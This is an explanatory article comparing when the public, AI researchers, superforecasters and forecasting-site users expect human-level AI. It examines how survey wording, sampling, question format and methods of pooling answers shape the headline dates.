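# When the public expects human-level AI, compared with what researchers and forecasters expect

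## Who is asked, what they are asked, and how the answers are summarised

Human-level artificial intelligence, now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans can do. Researchers have been asking people when to expect it for over fifty years. The earliest survey listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) was of 67 computer scientists in 1972. In the decades that followed, most respondents worked in or near AI. Polls of the general public are newer, and their results look hard to reconcile. In a 2018 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, described in the chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, the pooled public forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found that only 28.4% of respondents in Sweden in 2024 expected human-level AI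 at all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the public gave a later date than experts for AI that can complete a full working day's software task.

Differences between the surveys, rather than between the people, may explain part of this conflict. The Americans surveyed in 2018 gave probabilities for a machine that beats the median person at almost all tasks. The Swedes first had to choose between "will" and "will not" for a machine that does every type of job. The 2026 panel named a year for one kind of office work.

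### Who answers

The most reliable way to survey the general public is with a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of being invited. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited 4,046 randomly chosen Swedish adults to complete a web form and, after several reminders, a paper one. They received 1,026 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 25%, and acknowledge that people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. An online panel is cheaper. A company keeps a pool of volunteers, and analysts give more weight to answers from under-represented groups so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting corrects only for the traits included in the formula, and people who are paid to answer surveys on a computer may view computers differently from other people.

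Surveys of AI researchers usually draw their samples from lists of conference authors. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) this way. For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) drew on six publication venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague about its subject so that strong opinions on AI's future would not affect who replied.

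Choosing respondents from an author list matters because some earlier surveys questioned people at AGI conferences. People who already think AGI can be built are more likely to make a career of building it, and AI Impacts expects such groups to tend to predict early dates.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, uses a broader definition of "expert". Its initial 339 experts included economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. LEAP also asks members of the public the same questions. These are mostly people who had engaged closely with earlier research, and the institute reweights the sample to match the US population.

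LEAP also includes superforecasters, who qualify by their forecasting record and need no special knowledge of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) accept people who either ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or made highly accurate forecasts on the website Good Judgment Open. The tournament's questions looked between a few weeks and several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). Success on such questions is good evidence of skill at short-range forecasting, but much weaker evidence of skill at predicting a date decades away.

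Forecasting websites rely on self-selected users. Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, which combines the entries into a community median. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that such a crowd may over-represent technologists with a particular outlook. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it.) They add that a website needs a concrete test for AGI to settle a question, and that such a test is usually narrower and easier to pass than the general idea. This probably makes the websites' dates earlier.

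### Which event they are dating

The loosest questions are about a machine as smart as a person. In a 2017 pilot, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about computers "with the intelligence of an average human being", able to complete tasks and make decisions as successfully as such a person. This wording leaves respondents to decide what intelligence is. They may conclude that a chatbot already qualifies if they think of conversation, or that no machine ever will if they think of bringing up a child.

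ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Because the definition covers every task, a single task that machines cannot yet do better and more cheaply is enough to postpone the date. Zhang and Dafoe's main 2018 survey used a less demanding definition, which requires machines to outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a similar standard for researchers and kept the abbreviation HLMI, which can stand for "human-level" or "high-level" machine intelligence depending on the paper.

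ESPAI also asks about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do all the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. As Grace and colleagues note, this should in principle come at about the same time as HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the researchers' combined forecasts put it almost seventy years later. The word "occupation" may lead respondents to picture driverless lorries on every road and so to forecast when machines will be adopted, though the question asks only when they could be built. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that are easy to confuse: a capability exists somewhere, businesses use it widely, and its effects on society become measurable. Two forecasters can give very different dates without disagreeing if one is dating the first stage and the other the last.

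| Survey | Whom the machine must match or beat | How much of the work | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2017 pilot | The average human being | Tasks and decisions in general | None |
| US public, 2018 | The median human | Almost all economically relevant tasks | None |
| ESPAI, task question | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| ESPAI, occupation question | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people |
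| Swedish public, 2024 | Humans | All types of jobs | None |
| LEAP, 2026 | A professional at the 90th percentile | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the cost of human labour |

The LEAP definition requires a better worker than the others do but leaves out most physical labour, so a machine that could not wire a house might still meet it. LEAP panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The institute also uses a measure that needs no vote, the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The public's slower answer in 2026 concerned tasks of eight hours at 80% success. A person can consistently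 expect that milestone late and AGI early only if they think AGI does not require it, which is one reason to keep the two sets of results separate.

### How they give a date

In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate how likely an event is within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. Zhang and Dafoe used this form. In a fixed-probability question, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the event to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the researchers they surveyed to each form. The two forms should produce consistent forecasts, but in 2023 the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away on the fixed-year form and 17 on the fixed-probability form. The team does not know which form is more accurate and gives them equal weight.

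Questions for the general public are often simpler. In the Swedish questionnaire, respondents who thought AI would reach the milestone then ticked one of six time bands, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". Bands are easy to answer, but the last one has no end, so someone who expects human-level AI in 25 years ticks the same box as someone who expects it in 300.

Other surveys ask for a number of years or a date, without a probability. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear how people interpret this request. Many may give the year by which they think the event is more likely than not to have happened, but a cautious respondent could give the year by which they feel nearly sure it will have. A single date also hides the respondent's own uncertainty, which can be substantial. In LEAP's first three rounds, on the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues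 attributed 49% of the total variation to individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% to disagreement between experts.

Where respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, analysts can pool whole curves. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth rising curve (the cumulative form of the gamma distribution) to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival by year t, the pooled forecast for N people is the plain average:

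F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Zhang and Dafoe got the 2026 figure by applying this method to their American data. They also reported a simpler summary of the same answers, in which the median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028. The two figures are roughly consistent, but 2028 was the earliest year they asked about, so 2026 comes from the fitted curves. The 2026 calculation also leaves out the survey weights that would make the sample resemble the country.

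### Ten answers and several medians

Suppose in 2026 ten people answer the question "When will AI match humans?" One says it already has. Six name a year: 2029, 2031, 2036, 2046, 2056 and 2076. Three say "never".

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from "already" to "never". With ten answers, the middle falls between the fifth (2046) and the sixth (2056), and analysts usually take the halfway point, 2051. The "already exists" share is 10% and the "never" share is 30%. Leaving out the three "never" answers gives a median of 2036 for the remaining seven. This is a conditional median, because it counts only people who think the event will happen or has happened. Dropping the "already" answer as well gives 2041. The same ten answers can therefore produce headline dates up to fifteen years apart.

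The conditional median can move earlier even when people become more sceptical. If the people who named 2046, 2056 and 2076 switch to "never", six of the ten now give that answer, and it becomes the median for the whole group. But the conditional median falls from 2036 to 2030, because it now includes only the people who gave the earliest dates. A newspaper that had only the conditional median would report that the public expected human-level AI sooner than before.

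Four of the original ten answers fall in or before 2036, so we could also say that 40% of the respondents expect human-level AI within ten years. This figure is a share of people and does not mean that anyone put the chance at 40%.

Analysts treat answers of "never" in different ways. Fors Connolly and colleagues included people who gave this answer when calculating percentages, because they considered it a view about timing rather than a missing answer. This makes the median Swedish answer "never". Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years for researchers who wrote "never" or "infinity", and found that the exact number did not affect their analysis.

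In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely the panel is to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then when it will agree, assuming that it does. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. If one person held both views, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and they would not reach even odds until after 2050. Quoting "2050" without the 80% therefore overstates the experts' confidence.

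### What an answer is evidence of

LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated over four months. A respondent in an ordinary poll may answer in seconds, partway through a long form, without having thought about the question before. The date they give may then be a guess based on the question's wording or whatever they last read about AI, rather than a belief they already held. Fors Connolly and colleagues say they do not know how informed their respondents' guesses were. A poll of expectations can show which way a population leans when asked, but it cannot show on its own that people would give the same date next month or that they plan their working lives around it.

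Careless answers may not explain every gap between the public and the experts, though. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. The researchers' answers also cannot be assumed to be correct. Grace and colleagues point out that their participants have no known talent for forecasting, and that people whose answers differ so widely cannot all be close to the truth. The size of the gap between the public's median and the researchers' therefore does not show which is more accurate.

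## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

ESPAI provides the longest series of expert forecasts. AI Impacts has run the survey four times with almost identical questions. The dates in the table are the years in which the researchers' pooled forecast reaches a 50% chance of human-level AI.

| When AI Impacts asked | Respondents | Share who replied | Every task (HLMI) | Years ahead | Every occupation |
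|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | – | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round, the figure AI Impacts first published. Grace and colleagues later changed it to 2060 after small corrections to their code and data cleaning.

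The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round also drew on more publication venues, but this probably does not explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues. Forecasts for narrower tasks hardly changed, so they do not explain it either. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year. For 15 of the 18 tasks that the team compared with 2016, the newer forecasts were later.

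AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the table's last row come from an article in the Hungarian press, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supply the addresses. If people inside the companies expect faster progress than academics do, a fuller sample would have given a date earlier than 2042.

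A vague invitation may not keep out every bias. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that 95% of the people who answered a question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have left because of what it asked. But she also found that researchers with first degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives their pooled forecast in 2016 as 30 years, compared with 74 for researchers with first degrees from North America. By 2023 their forecast was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A perfectly balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

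### From three answers to one date

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023. Among researchers who received the fixed-probability form of the HLMI question, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose one person gave exactly those three answers. The gamma curve for this person has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, and the team chooses them to make this sum as small as possible, where F(t) is the height of the curve after t years:

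[F(5) − 0.1]² + [F(20) − 0.5]² + [F(50) − 0.9]²

A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fit this person's answers closely. The curve then passes 10% just before year 5, 50% in year 20 and 90% in about year 53. It also gives probabilities for years this person wasn't asked about, such as 81% by year 40. Researchers who received the fixed-year form were asked about year 40, and their median answer was 50%.

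A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed, so the poor fits had little effect on the headline date.

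The next step, averaging the probabilities across people's curves, matters more. Averaging their years instead would not work well, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Probabilities must fall between zero and 100%, which limits how far one person can move the pooled forecast.

But an average probability can hide a split. If one researcher puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, another at 45% and a third at 10%, the pooled forecast is 50%, though only one of the three gave a figure close to that. On the question about occupations, Adamczewski found that the probability curves for 2080 and 2100 fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The forecasts near zero keep the average down, so under the team's method the pooled chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

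Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean makes the pooled curve steeper. Adamczewski did this, and also combined the answers on tasks and occupations with equal weight. His version of the 2023 results gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the best-known estimate in the field, though both come from the same survey answers. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement.

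Researchers disagree more than any of these summaries suggests. In the same combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When the 2023 team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

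### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator thezvi called the 69-year gap between these dates "the weirdest part of the whole exercise" and asked whether researchers really expect society to have machines that do everything better than people and then leave them unused for generations.

Probably few researchers hold both the view about tasks and the view about occupations. AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the question about tasks and another 774 to the question about occupations, so the results don't require anyone to hold both views. Random assignment also makes it very unlikely that the groups differed much in outlook. The difference in answers must come from the questions or from what came just before them.

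Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents date full automation so much later than HLMI. Besides possible confusion between building machines and adopting them, they list several possible explanations. Only the people dating HLMI were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Some of those dating full automation may have allowed for a war or a collapse in research, though they would have to expect a lot of disaster to produce a delay of this size. Respondents may also think of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mental work.

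The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics, roughly the respondents' own field, drew the most suggestions, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Someone who has just pictured the job they think hardest to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who has only read an abstract sentence about "every task". This seems the most natural explanation, but AI Impacts has not tested it by changing the order.

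For an indirect estimate, the team also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, then extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But each projection covers only one research area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

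The two dates were 104 years apart in 2022 and, according to Portfolio's figures, 56 years apart in the latest round. Both are earlier than they were in 2022, so the wording affects the date but not the direction of change.

### Metaculus and the date that stays two years away

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, and its users can revise their forecasts at any time. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), does not require robotics. The harder one asks about a "general" system. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the same system must pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation), show skill at robotics, and score highly on both MMLU (an exam across many academic subjects) and APPS (a set of programming problems).

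| Date of the saved page | "Weakly general" median | "General" median | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Anthony's question page |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus's list of AGI questions |

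Between December 2024 and July 2026, a period of about nineteen months, the Metaculus community's forecast date for a "weakly general" system moved twenty months later. At every point in the table the community expected the system in roughly two years, so its view of how far away the system is has hardly changed. A newspaper could accurately report either the delay or the steady two-year estimate.

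The record for the harder, "general" question is less complete. An undated copy of Metaculus's page shows a median of July 2032. It lists fewer forecasters than the December 2024 copy, so it is probably older. The Longterm Wiki summary gives a median of mid-2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from 2026 to 2039. It is also undated, but it treats OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as current systems, which suggests 2025. By February 2026 the median had moved almost three years later, and it then came back by about six months, close to the July 2032 value. The "general" date therefore seems to have moved earlier and then returned to about where it was, while researchers' forecasts have moved steadily earlier.

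The medians alone do not show how uncertain these forecasts are. In July 2025, the median date for a "weakly general" system was less than two years away, but the middle half of the forecast ran from December 2025 to May 2030, a range of more than four years.

Metaculus's date for a "general" system is ten years earlier than ESPAI's latest date for HLMI. Metaculus's narrower test probably explains part of the gap, and the two sources also collected forecasts from different people at different times. LEAP's superforecasters, who are selected for their forecasting record, gave a later date than Metaculus. Their median in 2026 was 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

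### Choosing a number to compare with the public

Anyone who wants to report one expert date alongside a public poll has to choose from this range. Most of the evidence on what writers choose comes from research papers. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the date for every task, and one gave both that date and the date for every occupation. The sample is small, but the press seems to have the same preference. VentureBeat's headline used the 50% chance of machines beating humans at all tasks, though the article mentioned occupations further down.

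The choice of which forecast to compare with the public's can change the size of the gap and even its direction. If a 2026 poll put the public's median date at 2035, that would be seven years earlier than the latest ESPAI date for every task and 63 years earlier than the date for every occupation. But it would be three years later than the date for Metaculus's "general" question and seven years later than the date for its "weakly general" one.

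The fairest comparison uses the expert question closest in wording and date to the one the public answered. If a poll asked about machines that do "every type of job", the closest match may well be the neglected question about occupations. Neither ESPAI question is a good match for a poll about a computer as clever as an ordinary person, because both ask about machines that beat human workers at everything.

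A small survey in October 2026 used a looser definition. The publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning when they expected a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before ESPAI's 2042.

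It would be rash to treat this as the new expert view, because with 103 respondents, a few different answers could shift the median into the next band. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from nearly two more years of AI progress. But a writer who compared the Cybernews result with a public poll could easily conclude that the public expects human-level AI later than experts do.

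### Experts in AI, but not in forecasting

Since the first round, the survey's organisers have questioned how well their respondents can forecast. The 2016 team cited a long-running study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which crude statistical extrapolation predicted events better than the experts did. The team acknowledged that AI progress depends on scientific breakthroughs and might be even harder to predict.

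*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* argues that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress over longer periods has been impressively regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. AI performance in areas such as game playing and computer vision has followed similar trends, which experts could use in their forecasts. The paper adds that even if each expert guesses badly, averaging many guesses usually gives a better forecast than picking one expert at random.

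Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove errors that respondents share, such as the wording effects found in the survey. Even thousands of responses therefore cannot settle whether the fixed-year or the fixed-probability form of the HLMI question gives the better date. Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They write that when seemingly unimportant changes in wording shift the answers so much, even the pooled forecast is not an accurate guide. They still consider researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess, and want researchers' forecasts used alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

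In her 2025 *FAQ*, Grace also argues that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, usually one that nobody has written down. She says the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better. AI Impacts claims no more than that for them, and advises treating the figures as rough estimates.

In 2016 the researchers expected AI to translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. These dates have arrived or soon will, so anyone can check the forecasts against what happened. Accuracy over ten years would be only weak evidence that their HLMI forecasts are accurate.

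The changes between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves. A question wording that led everyone to give later dates in 2022 should have had much the same effect in 2024, so most of that effect cancels out when we compare the two rounds. The claim that researchers now expect human-level AI considerably sooner than they did in 2022 is therefore safer than the claim that they expect it in 2042.

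## Surveys that put the same kind of question to the public and to experts

The simplest way to compare two groups is to give both of them the same questionnaire. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, did so in early 2017. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, collected answers from 200 authors at two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 548 readers of a news article. He told all of them that HLMI meant a computer able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, from a list that ran from 2025 to 2100 and ended with "after 2100" and "never". These were the median answers:

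| Chance of HLMI | Article readers | AI authors | Robotics specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |

At a 50% probability, the readers' date was 22 years earlier than the AI authors'. At 90% it was 49 years earlier, but that figure is less reliable. Both expert dates at 90% fall after the last year on the list, so they must depend on whatever year Walsh assigned to the answer "after 2100".

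### Readers of an article about poker

Walsh recruited his non-experts through an article on The Conversation, a website that publishes news and opinion from universities. The article described how a program called Libratus had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, discussed a well-known study of which jobs machines could take over, and then invited readers to fill in the survey. Respondents had therefore just read two reasons to think that AI was advancing quickly, and might otherwise have given later dates.

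They were also an unusual group. About 36% of the website's readers were in Australia and 29% in the United States, 85% had a degree, and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more. These figures cover all the site's readers. Those who finished the article and then sorted 70 occupations into "at risk" and "not at risk" were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

The readers' median of 2039 is therefore not an estimate for any country's public. But the study shows that well-educated people outside the field expected HLMI decades sooner than specialists did. Both groups were surveyed in the same few weeks and given the same definition, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

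Walsh would have found almost no difference between his readers and the experts at 50% if he had used the sample from an earlier survey. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran that survey in 2012 and 2013, and Walsh took his question from it. Their 170 respondents gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance, one year later than Walsh's readers. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended a conference on building AGI. Walsh avoided that kind of sample by going to general AI and robotics conferences.

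Readers and experts were also closer on jobs than on dates. Before asking for dates, Walsh asked which of the 70 occupations machines were likely to be able to take over within two decades. The readers picked 36.5 on average, the AI authors 31.1 and the robotics specialists 29.0. The differences between readers and experts are statistically significant, but modest compared with the 22-year gap between their dates. People who picked fewer jobs tended to give later dates for HLMI, so the two sets of answers are broadly consistent.

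### Two thousand Americans in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) used a sample that was much more representative of a whole country. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and selected 2,000 who matched official population data on gender, age, race and education. The weights also took account of the 2016 presidential vote (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix A*).

The questionnaire asked about machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Its only example of such a task was asking subtle common-sense questions like those a travel agent asks, which may have led some people to think of customer service and overlook physical work such as construction. Respondents used a slider to show how likely such machines were within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence* gives the median answers as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

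The median of 54% is slightly misleading because it comes from people who gave no forecast. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* sorts the answers into seven bands and represents each band by its midpoint, such as 50% for answers between 40% and 60%. Zhang and Dafoe assigned the mean answer, 54%, to the 13% of the sample who skipped the question or answered "I don't know". When all 2,000 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, these people fill the places from about 48% to 61% of the way along, so the median falls among them. Among people who did give a forecast, the median is in the 40% to 60% band, which means the typical American with an opinion thought HLMI by 2028 was about as likely as not.

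This is still a very early date, but people also tend to choose "about as likely as not" when they have no idea. If many respondents did that, their answers would produce a 50% date close to the first year on the questionnaire, whichever year it was. Zhang and Dafoe's data don't rule this out, but it can't fully explain the result. In the sample, 39% put the chance by 2028 above 60%, and only 27% put it below 40%. Respondents also gave higher probabilities for later dates, with 41% considering HLMI more than 95% likely within 50 years.

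The average chance for 2028 was 54%, so the pooled curve has to cross 50% somewhat earlier, but the pooled date of 2026 depends on the shape of the fitted curves.

A respondent might answer 50%, 70% and 88%. A gamma curve with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 40 years comes close to all three answers, at 52%, 68% and 89%, and reaches 50% in year nine. But the curve also gives HLMI an 18% chance of arriving within the first year, which this person never said and might well have rejected. That early estimate results only from fitting the later part of the curve. It is therefore safer to read the pooled result as "shortly before 2028" than as a forecast for 2026 specifically.

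Technical training made a small difference. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave HLMI an average chance of 48% by 2028, compared with 55% for everyone else. The gap was wider for the 50-year forecast, where the averages were 69% and 81%. The graduates' forecasts still overlapped heavily with those of other Americans and were far earlier than the 2061 date that researchers had given in the 2016 round of ESPAI. A computing degree doesn't provide the expertise of a career in AI research, but the result counts against the idea that the public expects HLMI early simply because people don't know how computers work.

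### "Almost all" tasks and "every" task

Zhang and Dafoe compared the public's forecast of 2026, from their own survey, with the researchers' forecast of 2061, a gap of 35 years. One objection to this comparison is that the researchers' milestone, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, is harder to reach than the public's, so it should come later even if the two groups otherwise agree.

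Zhang and Dafoe gave two reasons for doubting that different definitions explain the gap, one of which was that the gap is too large. That argument looks weaker now than it did in 2019. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap between ESPAI's 2023 dates for tasks and occupations as a sign of how strongly wording affects researchers. If asking about occupations instead of tasks can move experts' dates by 69 years, wording could also produce a gap of 35 years. Sarma and colleagues also mix up the definitions, since the wording they give for HLMI, about "most human professions" and a "typical human", is the one that Müller, Bostrom and Walsh used.

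Their other reason was a July 2017 pilot survey of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They gave median chances of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, again expecting the milestone far sooner than the researchers did. Zhang and Dafoe say the pilot used the researchers' definition, but its wording refers to the average human being and doesn't mention "every task" or cost. The pilot therefore shows that the early dates didn't depend on one sample or one phrase, but not what the public would say about the researchers' harder milestone.

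A better test is to ask researchers about the easier milestone used in the public survey. Zhang, Dafoe and five colleagues nearly did this in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted 2,652 authors from two machine-learning conferences and obtained usable HLMI forecasts from 289. Their definition of HLMI covered "almost all" economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a database of the work that current occupations involve. As in the public survey, respondents were to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans.

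The one remaining difference was that the public's machine had to beat the median human at each task, whereas the researchers' machine had to beat "the median human paid to do that task". This hardly matters for taking a restaurant order, but it matters a great deal for heart surgery, because the median human can't do it at all, and a machine could beat that person while being much worse than any surgeon. Read literally, the researchers' milestone was still the harder one. Probably few members of the public read their question so literally, though, and someone who pictured a machine replacing a surgeon would have had roughly the researchers' standard in mind.

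The researchers' pooled forecast reached 50% in 2060. That was one year earlier than in the 2016 survey, which had asked about "every task" rather than "almost all", so the gap between the public and the researchers narrowed only from 35 years to 34. Even that one-year change may be due to a difference in method. When the team reanalysed the 2016 answers with the technique it used in 2019, the 2016 date became 2058, which means the researchers' forecast moved two years later even though the milestone was easier. That two-year difference is not statistically significant.

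The contrast is starker in the estimates for particular years. The researchers gave HLMI a 5% chance by 2030 and 18% by 2040, while the public's median estimates were 54% by 2028 and 70% by 2038. The gap is narrower for later dates, with the researchers at 63% by 2070 and the public at 88% by 2068.

Researchers may have come to expect later dates between 2016 and 2019, with the easier definition hiding the change. There is a little evidence for this. The team gave the "every task" wording again to people who had answered in 2016, and among the 49 whose answers it could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. That is 16 years later than the 2060 date from researchers given the easier wording, but this group's date was already four years later than its peers' in 2016, so the definition might account for about 12 years. With 49 people, the shift could also be due to chance. Either way,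 the objection fails, because the comparison with the public uses 2060, the date for the easier milestone.

The format of the questions doesn't explain the gap either. The public was asked only about fixed years, while some researchers were asked about fixed years and others were asked to name years. Those who named years gave timelines about 43% shorter. (The published figure of 57% is the coefficient from a model of the logarithm of the years, which converts to 43%.) Using only the researchers who were asked about fixed years would therefore push their date beyond 2060 and widen the gap.

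Walsh's results are similar. He asked experts about the easiest milestone, "most" professions at the level of a "typical" human, and the AI authors among them still said 2061. Three surveys of researchers between 2016 and 2019 used three different definitions, but their dates for even odds fell within a year of each other. Researchers in those years seem to have had a date in mind for "human-level AI" that didn't depend much on whether the question used "every", "almost all" or "most". Their dates shifted only when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks.

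The definitions do differ, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. The gap was 22 years when the wording was identical, though that comparison used a self-selected group of readers, and 34 years when the sample was representative and the wording was close. The remaining difference between a median human and a median professional could account for some of those 34 years, but nobody has measured how many.

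### The public's date arrives

The date in the Americans' pooled forecast from 2018 has now arrived, and people disagree about whether AGI already exists. The Americans were forecasting when machines would outperform people at nearly all paid work, which includes roofing, nursing and repairing lifts. Cybernews asked researchers only about intellectual tasks, so those who told it in October 2026 that AGI exists may still think the Americans' milestone is years away.

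Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 question also has no list of tasks and no judge for deciding whether HLMI exists, so two people could look at the same machines in 2028 and disagree. LEAP at least ties its AGI question to a vote of its panel.

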